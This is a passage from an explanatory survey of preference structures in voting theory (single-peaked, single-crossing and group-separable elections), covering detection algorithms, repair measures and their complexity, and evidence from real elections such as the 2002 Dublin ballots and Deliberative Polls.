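This method takes at most about m²n steps. A faster one computes the clone decomposition tree and checks that it has no P-nodes. Elkind and colleagues report that this takes time proportional to mn, but it is harder to program. A related problem in graph theory, modular decomposition, involves grouping the points of a network that have the same links to everything outside their group. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) connects clone decomposition trees to modular decomposition trees, and describes the linear-time algorithm for modular decomposition as complicated.

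### Comparing an axis, a voter order and a tree

An analyst who runs all three tests may obtain an order of the candidates, an order of the voters or a hierarchy of candidate groups. The votes determine these three to different degrees:

| | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Group-separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure found | Axis of candidates | Order of voters | Tree of candidate groups |
| What fits the votes | 2ᵏ axes, where k sets of two or more candidates fill the top places in every vote | One order and its reverse, apart from exchanging identical votes | One clone decomposition tree, but sometimes many trees with two branches at each split |
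| What fits if everyone casts the same vote over 20 candidates | 524,288 axes | Any order of the voters | About 1.8 billion trees with two branches at each split |

Two trees fit the city election because the last step allows a choice. Elkind and colleagues split the southern cities into France and the Iberian Peninsula by cutting after Nice, but the votes fit a split between Lisbon and the other two equally well. The clone decomposition tree shows this ambiguity as a Q-node with three branches, with Madrid in the middle. If a fifth voter agreed with the first except on the southern cities, and ranked those Madrid, Lisbon, Nice, only the split that groups Madrid with Lisbon would fit.

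New voters can narrow down the possible axes or trees. In a single-crossing election, however, only one order and its reverse fit the voters with different votes, so if a new voter joins and the election remains single-crossing, those earlier voters keep their places relative to one another.

The distances between voters are less reliable than their order, because they depend on which candidates run. The votes a b and b a are one swap apart. If a near-copy of b enters the election and both voters rank it just below b, the distance doubles, although both voters still rank a and b as before.

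An analyst can interpret an axis of candidates using what she knows about them, but to interpret a voter order she needs information about the voters, such as their incomes in the tax example. If the ballots are anonymous, she learns only that opinions run from one extreme ranking to another.

Small elections are single-crossing even more often than they are single-peaked or group-separable. With three voters and three candidates, 204 of the 216 possible elections are single-crossing, all except the 12 with a Condorcet cycle. Only 168 are single-peaked, and 168 are group-separable.

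### Combining the two orders

When an election has both an axis and a voter order, an analyst may want to know whether the voters and candidates can be placed on one line so that each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. A voter who prefers one candidate to another must stand on that candidate's side of the midpoint between them. Once the left-to-right order of the candidates is known, these conditions are linear inequalities, and standard software can quickly find positions that satisfy them or determine that none exist.

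When votes are single-peaked on several axes, an algorithm that tries only one may miss a way to place voters and candidates on a line so that each voter prefers nearer candidates. For example, the votes b c a d and c b d a are single-peaked on both the axis a, b, c, d and the axis d, b, c, a. On the first axis, we can place the candidates at −4, −1, 1 and 4 and each voter at her favourite. No placement works on the second axis. The first voter prefers b to c and the second prefers c to b, so the first must stand to the left of the second. But the first voter also prefers a to d and the second prefers d to a, so the first must stand to the right of the second.

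Doignon and Falmagne avoid trying every axis by looking for one that keeps the election single-crossing when we add it as the first vote and its reverse as the last. Such an axis always exists if the votes are both single-peaked and single-crossing. If suitable positions exist on any axis, they exist on every axis that passes this test, so trying one is enough.

### When the votes are incomplete

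Single-crossing votes are harder to detect than single-peaked ones when voters do not strictly rank all the candidates. For rankings with ties, finding a single-peaked axis takes polynomial time, but Elkind and colleagues report that it is NP-complete to decide whether breaking the ties can make the votes single-crossing. The problem is easy only under a stricter definition, in which voters who are indifferent between two candidates must stand between the supporters of one and the supporters of the other. *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (2019) proves that detection is also NP-complete if each voter ranks only some of the candidates, without ties.

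*Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether approval ballots, on which voters only mark the candidates they find acceptable, could have come from single-crossing rankings. Suppose voters 1 and 3 approve a but not b, and voter 2 approves b but not a. Voter 2 cannot stand between the other two in a single-crossing order, so if we place 1 before 2, we must also place 3 before 2. Following these links sorts all such choices into groups, each with only two possible settings.

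For arbitrary lists of such requirements, finding compatible settings is NP-hard. For approval ballots, which have two grades, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved, partly with a computer, that compatible settings always exist unless a single bundle contradicts itself. Their algorithm finds these settings quickly. They also showed that no finite list of forbidden patterns describes the ballots that fail. They leave open the case of a fixed scale with three or more grades.

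### When the order is known in advance

Complete votes are much easier to check when the order is known in advance. If the axis is known, officials can check each ballot separately. If voters are ordered by income, the distance check along that order is enough.

For incomplete votes, a known order helps single-peaked elections more than single-crossing ones. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any consistent set of pairwise comparisons fits a fixed axis, but the problem is NP-complete when the axis is unknown. Rankings with ties are also easy to test against a fixed voter order. They fit if, whenever two voters rank a pair of candidates the same way, no voter between them ranks it the opposite way.

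This check is not sufficient when voters compare only a few pairs. Suppose voters 1 to 5 stand in that order. Voters 1 and 5 say only that they prefer a to b, voters 2 and 4 only that they prefer b to c, and voter 3 only that she prefers c to a. No voter contradicts two others who agree, so the check passes. But voter 3 stands between 1 and 5, so she must prefer a to b, and between 2 and 4, so she must prefer b to c. These preferences form a cycle with her preference for c over a, so no ranking fits. Elkind and colleagues report that fixing the order of the voters does not always make the problem easy because of such hidden conflicts.

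## How is closeness to a structure measured when the votes do not fit exactly?

The detection algorithms only determine whether the votes fit a structure exactly. We can measure how far the votes are from fitting by counting the changes needed, such as deleting voters or candidates, swapping neighbouring candidates, merging candidates that are near-copies, or using several axes instead of one. Counting different kinds of change can give different answers about which of two elections is closer to a structure.

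### Three ways to count repairs

Suppose the candidates are five tax rates, a to e from lowest to highest. A hundred voters cast a b c d e and another hundred cast the reverse, so only the axis a, b, c, d, e and its reverse fit. In one election, a single further voter misreads the ballot and casts a e b d c. In another, 20 further voters cast a c d e b, because b is the present rate and they reject it on principle. To make each election single-peaked, we need at least this many repairs of each kind:

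| Further votes | Voters to delete | Candidates to delete | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter: a e b d c | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Twenty voters: a c d e b | 20 | 1 | 60 |

The first election is closer to single-peaked if we count voters or swaps, and the second is closer if we count candidates. The voter who misread the ballot needs four swaps because e has to move down past b, d and c, and d has to move down past c. Deleting one candidate does not make her vote single-peaked, since her ranking of any four of the rates still has a valley. In the second election, deleting b makes every vote single-peaked.

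Elkind and colleagues explain which deviations each measure suits. Deleting voters makes sense when a few people misunderstood the question or hold unusual theories about taxation. Deleting candidates makes sense when voters judge a few options by a different standard, as with the present tax rate. Counting swaps is a finer measure and suits small errors spread over many ballots. If every voter ranks one pair of adjacent candidates in the wrong order, restoring the structure could require deleting most of the electorate, but only one swap per vote.

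We can add up the swaps in all votes or count only those in the vote that needs the most. We can also let each voter drop a few candidates of her own instead of deleting the same ones for everybody.

A small distance does not rule out a majority cycle. The three-voter Condorcet cycle is one voter, one candidate or one swap away from being single-peaked. Whether a cycle can be ruled out depends on how the distance compares with the majority margins. If deleting 20 voters leaves a single-peaked election with a transitive majority relation, and every pairwise contest in the full election has a margin above 20 votes, then the full election's majority relation is also transitive. Each deletion changes a margin by one, so 20 deletions cannot change the winner of any contest. For swaps, margins above twice the number of swaps give the same guarantee, because each swap changes one margin by two.

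### Why one deletion is easy and the other hard

Finding the fewest candidates to delete to make votes single-peaked takes polynomial time, but finding the fewest voters to delete is NP-hard. For single-crossing votes, the voter problem takes polynomial time and the candidate problem is NP-hard. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2012) gives the polynomial-time method for single-peaked votes, and *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger, 2016) gives the one for single-crossing votes.

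The easy deletion removes items that the structure places on a line, so an algorithm can move along that line and decide which to keep. For single-peaked votes with a known axis, it goes from left to right and records, for every two candidates j and l, the largest set it can keep that ends in j followed by l. It can add l after k and j if no voter ranks j below both k and l. Any valley shows up among three neighbouring kept candidates, so this check is enough and the algorithm doesn't need to track the earlier ones. When the axis is unknown, the algorithm builds it while choosing which candidates to keep.

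For single-crossing votes, we order the voters along a line. We choose a first voter and list, for every other voter, the pairs of candidates on which the two disagree. In a single-crossing order, each voter's list contains the list of the voter before. We therefore draw an arrow from voter u to voter v whenever v's list contains u's, and look for the longest path.

In the earlier example, the five voters, in order, had the rankings a b c d, b a d c, b d a c, d b c a and d c b a. Suppose a sixth voter casts a c b d. She disagrees with the first voter only on b and c, but the next three voters agree with the first on that pair, so no path starting from the first voter can include her along with any of those three. The longest path has five voters, and we delete the sixth.

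The hard deletion problems can encode vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest points that touch every line of a network. For single-peaked votes, Bredereck and colleagues create a voter for every point and three candidates for every line. All voters rank these triples in the same order. Within each triple, every voter ranks the candidates a b c, except the two voters at the ends of that line, who rank them c a b and b c a. Together with any third voter, these two form a Condorcet cycle, which fits no axis. Unless we delete everyone else, we must therefore delete at least one of the two, so the deleted voters include an end of every line.

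Finding the fewest candidates to delete so that the votes become single-crossing is hard even when the order of the voters is known. We can draw a graph whose vertices are the candidates and join two of them if they change places more than once along the voter order. We must then delete at least one candidate from each joined pair, which is vertex cover again, since every graph arises from some election. By contrast, finding the fewest voters to delete so that the votes become single-peaked is hard in general but trivial when the axis is known, because we delete exactly the voters whose rankings have a valley on it.

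For group-separable votes, Bredereck and colleagues proved that voter deletion and candidate deletion are both NP-complete. The tree of groups that describes such votes does not put the voters or the candidates on a line. The construction with triples also works here unchanged. This is because the Condorcet cycle is not group-separable, and once one end of every edge is deleted, each triple splits into a group of one candidate and a group of two.

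The table shows the results that Elkind and colleagues collect. The factor says how close a known fast method is guaranteed to come, so factor 2 means that it deletes at most twice as many as necessary:

| Condition | Fewest voters deleted | Fewest candidates deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | NP-complete (factor 2) | about m³n steps |
| Single-crossing | about m²n³ steps | NP-complete (factor 6) |
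| Group-separable | NP-complete (factor 2) | NP-complete (factor 4) |
| Value-restricted | NP-complete (factor 3) | NP-complete (factor 3) |

The factors come from *On Detecting Nearly Structured Preference Profiles* (Elkind and Lackner, 2014), whose methods use the forbidden patterns. The simplest method is to find a pattern, delete every candidate in it, and repeat until no pattern remains. Any solution must delete at least one candidate from each pattern found. The patterns for single-crossing votes involve at most six candidates, so this method deletes at most six times the minimum.

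The problem becomes hard again if each voter can drop different candidates. Erdélyi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an axis on which every vote becomes single-peaked after each voter drops at most a given number of candidates.

### Merging near-copies

Merging clones, the candidates ranked next to one another in every vote, can make votes single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a city that wants to build a library on its main street and has several designs for each site. Residents may rank the sites by distance from home, which gives single-peaked preferences over the sites, but rank the designs for each site by taste. If we treat all designs for a site as one candidate, the votes become single-peaked.

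Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko ask how to do this while keeping as many candidates as possible. Their method starts with all candidates merged into one and splits the groups again, following the clone decomposition tree from the top. It keeps a split if the votes are still single-peaked and undoes it otherwise. In the earlier election with five drinks, it goes like this:

1. Splitting the drinks into hot and cold leaves two candidates, which always fit an axis.
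2. Splitting the hot drinks into coffee and tea gives the votes coffee, tea, cold; tea, coffee, cold; and cold, tea, coffee. They fit the axis coffee, tea, cold.
3. Splitting tea into black and green fails, because no axis fits the resulting votes.
4. Splitting the cold drinks fails too, because juice, soda and coffee would each come last in one vote.

The result has three candidates: coffee, tea and cold drinks. The order in which we try the splits does not matter, because Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko prove that if several splits each keep the votes single-peaked, they also do so together. The full method also handles Q-nodes with three or more branches, where the best solution may merge only some of the branches, and still runs in polynomial time.

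The voters could then first elect a group by the median rule and then choose a winner from it. Here the median favourite is tea, and the majority picks black tea, which is the Condorcet winner of the original election.

Some votes can be made single-crossing by merging clone sets, which are groups of candidates that every voter ranks consecutively. Doing this while keeping as many candidates as possible is NP-hard, but it takes polynomial time if the voter order is known. Any two candidates who change places more than once along that order must end up in the same group, so we merge the smallest clone set that contains both, and there are no other choices to make.

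Another measure is the *width*, the size of the largest merged group. The drinks election has single-peaked width 2. Computing the smallest possible width takes polynomial time for both the single-peaked and single-crossing structures. Some fast methods for electing committees still work when the width is small, so the width also indicates how much of the computational benefit remains.

### Several axes instead of one

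Sometimes the voters all have consistent views but judge the candidates by different standards. *Explaining Preferences by Multiple Patterns in Voters' Behavior* describes an election in which some voters rank the parties by their covid-19 policy and others by their place on the left-right spectrum, so each group has its own axis. The measure of closeness is the smallest number of axes, or trees, such that every vote fits at least one.

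Yongjie Yang proved that one can decide in polynomial time whether votes can be split into two groups, each single-peaked on its own axis. Kraiczy and Elkind proved the same for group-separable votes, including when only caterpillar trees are allowed, and for value-restricted votes. With three or more groups, the problem is NP-hard for single-peaked, group-separable and value-restricted votes.

The difference comes from the forbidden patterns. If each of a, b and c is ranked last among the three in some votes, these votes fall into three groups according to which is last. Neither camp may contain votes from all three groups, so two of the groups must lie entirely in opposite camps, and only the third can be divided between them. The algorithm tries each pair of groups as the two undivided ones.

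In the main case, where each group fits its own axis, every voter in the third group then has two options, and each forbidden pattern restricts at most two of these voters. Fast methods exist for such problems. With three camps, the task resembles colouring the points of a network with three colours so that joined points differ, which is NP-hard.

Votes that fit two axes can still produce a majority cycle. In the Condorcet cycle, the votes a b c and b c a share an axis and c a b fits another. The number of axes needed also means little when there are few voters. Any two votes over three candidates fit a common axis, so ten axes can explain any 20 such votes.

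### Swaps to the nearest tree

If we know the axis, finding the fewest swaps that make a vote single-peaked takes about m³ steps for m candidates. The last place must go to a candidate at one of the two ends of the axis, and moving her there takes as many swaps as there are candidates below her. We try both ends, repeat this for the remaining stretch of the axis, and store the best result for every stretch. If we don't know the axis, finding the fewest swaps is NP-complete, even with a fixed number of voters.

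Kemeny's rule is a special case of this problem. If all votes must become identical, the Kemeny ranking requires the fewest swaps in total. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (September 2026) uses this link to study how many swaps are needed to make an election group-separable.

For caterpillar trees, where candidates split off one at a time, the problem is NP-complete even with four voters. The proof starts with votes whose Kemeny ranking we want to find and adds two long rows of new candidates at the bottom of each. All voters rank the first row in the same order, but the first voter ranks the second row in the reverse of everyone else's order. Changing this arrangement would take more swaps than are allowed. If we look only at the original candidates and the two ends of the second row, x and y, the first voter's ballot ends in x y and all the others end in y x.

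If two votes fit the same caterpillar, and one ends in x y and the other in y x, they must rank all the other candidates in the same order. The candidate who splits off first must be first or last in each vote. She cannot be x or y, because each of them is second to last in one vote. Since x and y fill the last two places, she must be first in both votes. We can remove her and repeat the argument. The original votes must therefore become identical, and making them identical with the fewest swaps is Kemeny's problem, which is NP-hard with four voters.

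For balanced trees, Faliszewski and colleagues also prove NP-completeness, but their construction needs many voters. Whether the problem is still hard with a small fixed number of voters is open. They show how delicate the question is with simpler requirements that each capture one feature of a balanced tree:

| What the votes must have in common | Finding the fewest swaps |
|---|---|
| The same top half of the candidates, in any order | Polynomial time |
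| The same two halves, but each voter chooses which is on top | NP-complete, but fast with few voters |
| The same top, middle and bottom third | NP-complete |
| The same pair in places 1 and 2, the same pair in places 3 and 4, and so on | NP-complete even with four voters |

The first requirement is easy because choosing the candidates with the best average positions as the top half always takes the fewest swaps. If a candidate outside that half had a better average position than one inside, exchanging the two would save swaps. When each voter may choose which half is on top, we can try all 2ⁿ combinations of choices, but this is practical only for small n.

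For group-separable elections in general, nobody has found a polynomial-time method or proved that the problem is NP-hard. One obstacle is that the tree may have any shape, while the proofs for caterpillars and balanced trees each rely on a single shape.

### Two exact methods

One exact method is fast when there are few candidates. For every set of candidates, it finds the fewest swaps that make the votes over that set group-separable. It tries each split of the set into two parts, counts the swaps needed for every vote to rank one part entirely above the other, and adds the stored swap counts for the two parts. The counts can be added because swaps inside a part do not affect swaps between the parts. With m candidates, the running time grows as 3ᵐ for general trees and as 2ᵐ for caterpillars, where each split removes a single candidate. For 20 candidates, 3ᵐ is about 3.5 billion and 2ᵐ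 is about a million.

The other method is fast when the votes need few swaps, however many candidates and voters there are. It looks for a forbidden pattern in the current votes. At least one of the comparisons in that pattern has to change, so the method tries reversing each one in its vote, continuing each time with one swap fewer in the budget.

Reversing one comparison can leave a voter with circular preferences. If she ranks a b c and we reverse only her comparison of a and c, she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The search then also reverses one of the other two comparisons. It stops when no forbidden pattern is left or when it has used all the reversals it is allowed.

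The number of comparisons in the patterns determines the running time. For group separability, the two-voter pattern takes three comparisons per vote to specify and the three-voter pattern takes two. Each pattern therefore has six comparisons in total, so a budget of d swaps leads to at most 6ᵈ branches. The bound is also 6ᵈ for single-peaked votes, 8ᵈ for caterpillars and 9ᵈ for single-crossing votes.

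The method works for every condition with a finite list of forbidden patterns. For total swaps, it settles whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of swaps, which Elkind and colleagues had listed as an open question.

The guarantee helps only when a handful of swaps is enough to make the votes fit. A budget of eight swaps already gives about 1.7 million branches, and elections with 96 voters usually need far more than eight. When Faliszewski and colleagues timed several methods on caterpillars, the branching search was the slowest, even slower than trying every caterpillar. The method based on sets of candidates did best except when the votes were nearly identical. Standard optimisation software, which often works well on NP-hard problems, was too slow to be practical.

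### Which structure is nearest?

Faliszewski and colleagues measured the distances on artificial elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters. They generated 1,000 elections of each kind and computed the fewest swaps that would make each election single-peaked or group-separable. They did not measure the distance to single-crossing elections. The table gives the average number of swaps per vote, out of a possible 28:

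| How the votes arise | Caterpillar | Balanced tree | Any tree | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one vote with little noise (level 0.1) | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Copies of one vote with more noise (0.5) | 3.99 | 4.62 | 3.98 | 3.67 |
| Copies of one vote with strong noise (0.7) | 4.66 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.35 |
| Impartial culture | 4.82 | 6.57 | 4.82 | 7.00 |
| Pólya urn, moderate copying | 2.93 | 4.48 | 2.85 | 4.06 |
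| Single-crossing | 2.76 | 3.39 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| Voters and candidates at random points in a square | 2.88 | 3.69 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| The same in five dimensions | 3.88 | 5.09 | 3.82 | 4.29 |

Every kind of election could be made group-separable with fewer than five swaps per vote on average, although a few single elections needed slightly more. Votes drawn completely at random needed 4.82, so a distance of four or five swaps is almost no evidence that voters think in groups. Only a distance well below what random votes need would count as evidence.

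The nearest structure depends on how the votes are generated. A single-peaked axis was nearest in 93% of single-crossing elections and 94% of those with noise level 0.5. A caterpillar tree was nearest in 99% of elections with noise level 0.7 and in every election under impartial culture. In elections generated from random points in a square, the nearest structure was an axis in 33% of cases and a tree that was neither a caterpillar nor balanced in 58%.

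Caterpillars fit disordered votes relatively well because, in the measurements of outer diversity, a random vote is on average only 5.4 swaps from a caterpillar fixed in advance. Choosing the best caterpillar for the 96 votes lowers the average only to 4.82. Votes that fit a balanced tree are on average 3.12 swaps from a caterpillar, while votes that fit a caterpillar are 6.48 swaps from a balanced tree, about as far as random votes are. So when the nearest structure is a caterpillar, the votes may just be disordered.

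Faliszewski and colleagues also found that the repairs often make an election more polarised, moving the votes closer to an even split between one ranking and its reverse.

### Do the winners survive the repair?

An analyst might replace the votes with the nearest structured ones to use a fast algorithm, but this is reasonable only if it rarely changes the result. Faliszewski and colleagues tested this on 200 elections of each kind, using plurality (which counts first places), the Borda rule, and Copeland's rule (which gives a candidate one point for each rival she beats and half a point for each tie). They counted a replacement as successful if the original and modified elections shared at least one winner.

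The repairs kept the original winner at least half of the time, and more often when the original votes had more structure. With eight candidates, a random pick would match the original winner about one time in eight, so the repaired votes keep much of the information. But a method that may change the winner in up to half of elections is too unreliable to decide a real one.

Making the votes fit a caterpillar tree often took the fewest swaps, but it also changed the winner most often under plurality and Copeland's rule. Balanced trees kept the original winner most often under Copeland's rule, and single-peaked votes did so under plurality.

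The likely reason is that in a caterpillar election one candidate must come first or last in every vote. The repair moves that candidate to the top of some ballots and the bottom of others, which can change who is ranked first most often, even when the repair takes few swaps.

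## Do real votes have any of these structures?

Exact single-peakedness is very rare in real elections. By 2017, PrefLib, a public library of preference data, held more than 300 elections in which every voter ranked all the candidates without ties. None of them was single-peaked, according to PrefLib's founders, Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh, in *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective* (2017).

A few odd votes are enough to destroy an exact structure. An election with three candidates is single-peaked only if at least one of them is never ranked last, and among thousands of voters, each candidate usually gets at least one last-place ranking. If each voter independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from a shared axis, the chance that nobody departs from it is about 90% with 100 voters and about one in 22,000 with 10,000 voters.

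The 2017 count may be out of date, because the library has grown. For a 2026 study, Faliszewski and colleagues found 3,685 elections in it with complete, strict votes over 3 to 15 candidates. They report which structure is nearest to each election, but not how many elections fit one exactly. If even a few hundred of the newer elections are very small, some of them probably fit an axis. However, small elections often fit one by chance.

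### How many voters fit the best axis

A more informative measure is the largest number of voters who fit a single axis. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier measured this for two Dublin constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (2013). Their main tests used only the ballots that ranked every candidate.

Their algorithm builds axes from the outside in, as the detection method does, and counts how many voters still fit each unfinished axis. If that number is no higher than the count for the best finished axis so far, the algorithm abandons the unfinished one. For nine candidates, it completed only two of the 181,440 possible axes and took less than a second.

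| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Fit the best single axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Fit the best pair of axes found | 2,498 (65.7%) | 1,732 (47.3%) |
| Fit a pair of axes after each voter drops a few candidates | 3,788 (99.7%), dropping up to 2 | 3,645 (99.5%), dropping up to 3 |

The single-axis shares are tiny but higher than chance would produce. An axis over nine candidates fits 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings, so about three of 3,800 random ballots would fit any given axis. Choosing the best of all axes raises that number somewhat, but it stays far below 109.

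Relaxing the single-axis model helped little. No axis fits more than 109 of the Dublin West ballots, so covering them all would take at least 35 axes, and Dublin North would need at least 262. A single axis fits everyone only if each voter may drop all but two candidates, but any ranking of two candidates fits every axis. In a preliminary test that included ballots ranking only some of the candidates, the best axis fitted only 6% of voters in Dublin West and 6.5% in Dublin North.

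Complete ballots may make voters look less consistent than they are. Only about one in eight Dublin West voters ranked all nine candidates, and some of those who did may have filled in the lower places carelessly. One careless choice near the bottom of a ballot is enough to create a valley.

### What a pair of axes requires

With two axes, a vote fits if the voter ranks x above y whenever x lies between her favourite and y on *both* axes. If x lies between them on only one axis, she may rank x and y in either order, so adding a second axis removes requirements.

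With four candidates, a second axis can remove every restriction on the votes. With the axes a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c, no candidate lies between the same two others on both axes, so all 24 possible votes fit, including the three votes of the Condorcet cycle. Elkind and colleagues prove that two axes are enough for any votes over four candidates, and three for any votes over 16.

With nine candidates, a few requirements remain. Take the axes a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i and f, g, h, i, a, b, c, d, e. A candidate lies between two others on both axes only if all three belong to the group a to e or all three to the group f to i. A voter therefore only has to rank the candidates in her favourite's group in a single-peaked way, and she may place the others anywhere. About 22% of all possible votes meet this requirement, while 0.07% are single-peaked on a single axis. For 12 candidates in two groups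 of six, the shares are 4.4% and 0.0004%.

The Dublin shares of 65.7% and 47.3% are well above these figures, so the voters' rankings do have something in common. But the jump from 2.9% to 65.7% is partly due to the much weaker condition. Two axes also don't rule out majority cycles, so a good fit provides none of the guarantees that make a single axis useful. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker assumption has less predictive power, and call their findings preliminary because they come from only two constituencies.

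### Which structure is nearest in PrefLib

Faliszewski and colleagues also looked for the nearest structure to each PrefLib election, counting swaps as in their artificial elections. They allowed an hour per election and obtained results for 3,102 of the 3,685. One dataset, called Habermas, contains 2,710 elections, so the overall shares mainly describe that dataset. The results differ by kind of data:

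- In rankings from sports events, a tree of groups is usually nearest, often a caterpillar.
- In elections based on charts, a single-peaked axis is nearest much more often.
- In data from experiments, an axis is nearest in about half of the elections and a tree in the rest.

Even the structure nearest to a set of votes may fit them poorly. Random votes are also nearest to a caterpillar structure, so the sports results may partly reflect disorder. Charts that largely agree, like slightly noisy copies of one ranking, could be nearly single-peaked even if no common dimension lies behind them.

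As the number of candidates grows, the nearest structure is more often a tree that is neither a caterpillar nor balanced, and less often a caterpillar. This shift partly comes from the comparison itself, because every tree over three candidates is a caterpillar and larger sets allow more shapes. The share of elections nearest to an axis shows no clear trend.

PrefLib is also not a random sample of the decisions people make. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counted 701 elections then in the library. Only 165 of them, from eight sources, had ten or more candidates and not too many ties.

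### Left and right in French elections

French pollsters usually list presidential candidates from left to right, but they don't all use the same order. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (Delemazure, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies how to derive such an order from approval ballots. A ballot fits an order if the approved candidates are consecutive in it.

Approval ballots fit an axis much more easily than rankings do. With ten candidates, 55 of the 1,023 possible approval ballots fit a given axis, or about 5%, compared with 0.014% of rankings. Approval ballots also don't record how a voter ranks the candidates she dislikes, so they avoid errors from careless ranking of those candidates. This may be why experiments by Delemazure and colleagues suggest that approvals can lead to better axes than rankings.

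Other researchers had already derived axes from voting experiments during the 2012 and 2017 presidential elections. They chose the axis that required adding the fewest approvals to close all the gaps, and the resulting axes were close to the left-right orders discussed in the media. A familiar political order can therefore be recovered from ballots even when many of them do not fit it.

The derived axis depends partly on how one counts misfits. Suppose the axis is a, b, c, d and a voter approves only a and d. This is one misfit if we count ballots that don't fit the axis, or if we count the approvals we must remove, since dropping a or d closes the gap. It is two if we count the approvals we must add, for b and c. Delemazure and colleagues compare five such measures and prove that no method that adds up a penalty for each ballot can both place identical candidates side by side and keep the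 order of the others unchanged when one of the identical candidates withdraws.

Even a correct left-right order does not tell us how far apart the parties are. *The Geometry of Alliances* (2026) models where voters turn in French run-offs when their own candidate is out. It first places all parties on one line, using expert scores from 0 for the extreme left to 10 for the extreme right, and assigns voters to the nearest remaining party. Under this rule, every centrist voter supports the far-right National Rally in any direct contest with the left-wing alliance. The study concludes that a single axis cannot capture the distances between parties. This is a problem for the stricter model in which voters rank candidates by distance, but not for single-peakedness itself, which allows a centrist to prefer either side.

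### Does discussion bring voters onto one axis?

Some political theorists argue that voters who discuss an issue may come to see it along the same dimension even if they still disagree about what to do. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this "meta-agreement". For example, people who discuss electricity may learn that coal is the cheapest and dirtiest option, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between on both. Someone who cares most about the environment would then rank wind first, gas second and coal last.

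They tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. In these events, organisers interview a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts with opposing views. At the end they answer the same questions again. List and colleagues compared the share of participants who fitted the best axis before and after:

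| Issue | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy in Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Goals of electricity policy in Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| The British monarchy | 3 | 65% | 65% |

These shares depend partly on the number of options. A strict ranking of three options fits two thirds of all possible axes, so the average axis fits two thirds of the voters, and the best axis fits at least as many. The best axis fits at least one third of voters when there are four options, and at least 13% when there are five. Ties can push the share slightly below these minimums, as in the British poll.

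The share rose by ten percentage points on average across the 13 issues, and the increase was statistically significant in nine by a rough test. The gains came from issues that had received little or moderate public attention, while the average change on the three prominent issues was close to zero. The largest rise was for tax revenue, where the options have an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

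Agreement on first choices fell in nine of the 13 cases, so the participants did not simply converge on one option. In the ten cases with enough factual questions, those who answered more of them correctly at the end moved closer to a common axis by 15 points on average, compared with 5 points for the others. This counts against the suspicion that people only copied the rankings of politicians they liked, although knowledgeable participants may differ in other ways too.

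The before-and-after comparison has no control group, so something other than the discussions might have caused the change. An experiment in New Haven partly addresses this problem by having half of the participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss tax revenue first. In both halves, the share who fitted an axis on tax revenue rose largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

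The evidence is also limited because no poll offered more than five options, and because national elections resemble the prominent issues, on which discussion made little difference. On those issues, the share of less knowledgeable participants who fitted the best axis fell by 11 points on average after discussion. In the Australian and airport polls, this was largely because their best axis changed while some of them kept their old rankings.

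Critics also object on philosophical grounds that meta-agreement is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. It requires people to describe the question in the same terms, place the options in the same order and judge them by that order alone. A person who opposes a monarchy for religious reasons and one who opposes it because of its cost may reasonably refuse to do so.

### Why cycles are rare anyway

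Exact structures are rare in real votes, but so are majority cycles. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies from 1970 to 1998 that suggest cycles are rare, as do the earlier checks of hundreds of ranked-choice elections. List and colleagues note that not all researchers accept this conclusion. In their own data, all 13 issues had at least a weak Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, even a question about the goals of electricity policy on which the best axis initially fitted only 24% of participants.

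Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, whose 2006 book Sui and colleagues summarise, observed that real votes rarely satisfy even value restriction, although cycles are almost entirely absent. The lack of cycles therefore doesn't imply that the votes have a hidden structure.

The reason is that value restriction depends on which rankings occur, while the majority relation depends on how many voters hold each. Suppose 1,000 voters rank three candidates, and all six rankings occur:

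| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 300 | c b a | 100 | 200 for a b c |
| b a c | 200 | c a b | 100 | 100 for b a c |
| a c b | 150 | b c a | 150 | none |

These votes are not value-restricted, so they are not single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable. But there is no cycle, because a beats b by 550 to 450 and both beat c by 650 to 350.

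Two opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise contest, so we can remove them in pairs without changing any margin. The 300 votes that remain are single-peaked. If voters favour some rankings clearly enough, the remaining votes can have one of these structures even though the full set does not. Random votes with all rankings equally likely do not favour any ranking, so they are a poor guide to how often real elections produce cycles.

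Approximate structure makes cycles less likely. List and colleagues simulated random elections with three candidates and found that a Condorcet winner exists more often when more voters fit the best axis. But the absence of a cycle doesn't show that voters share an axis, because a lean in opinion can also prevent cycles.

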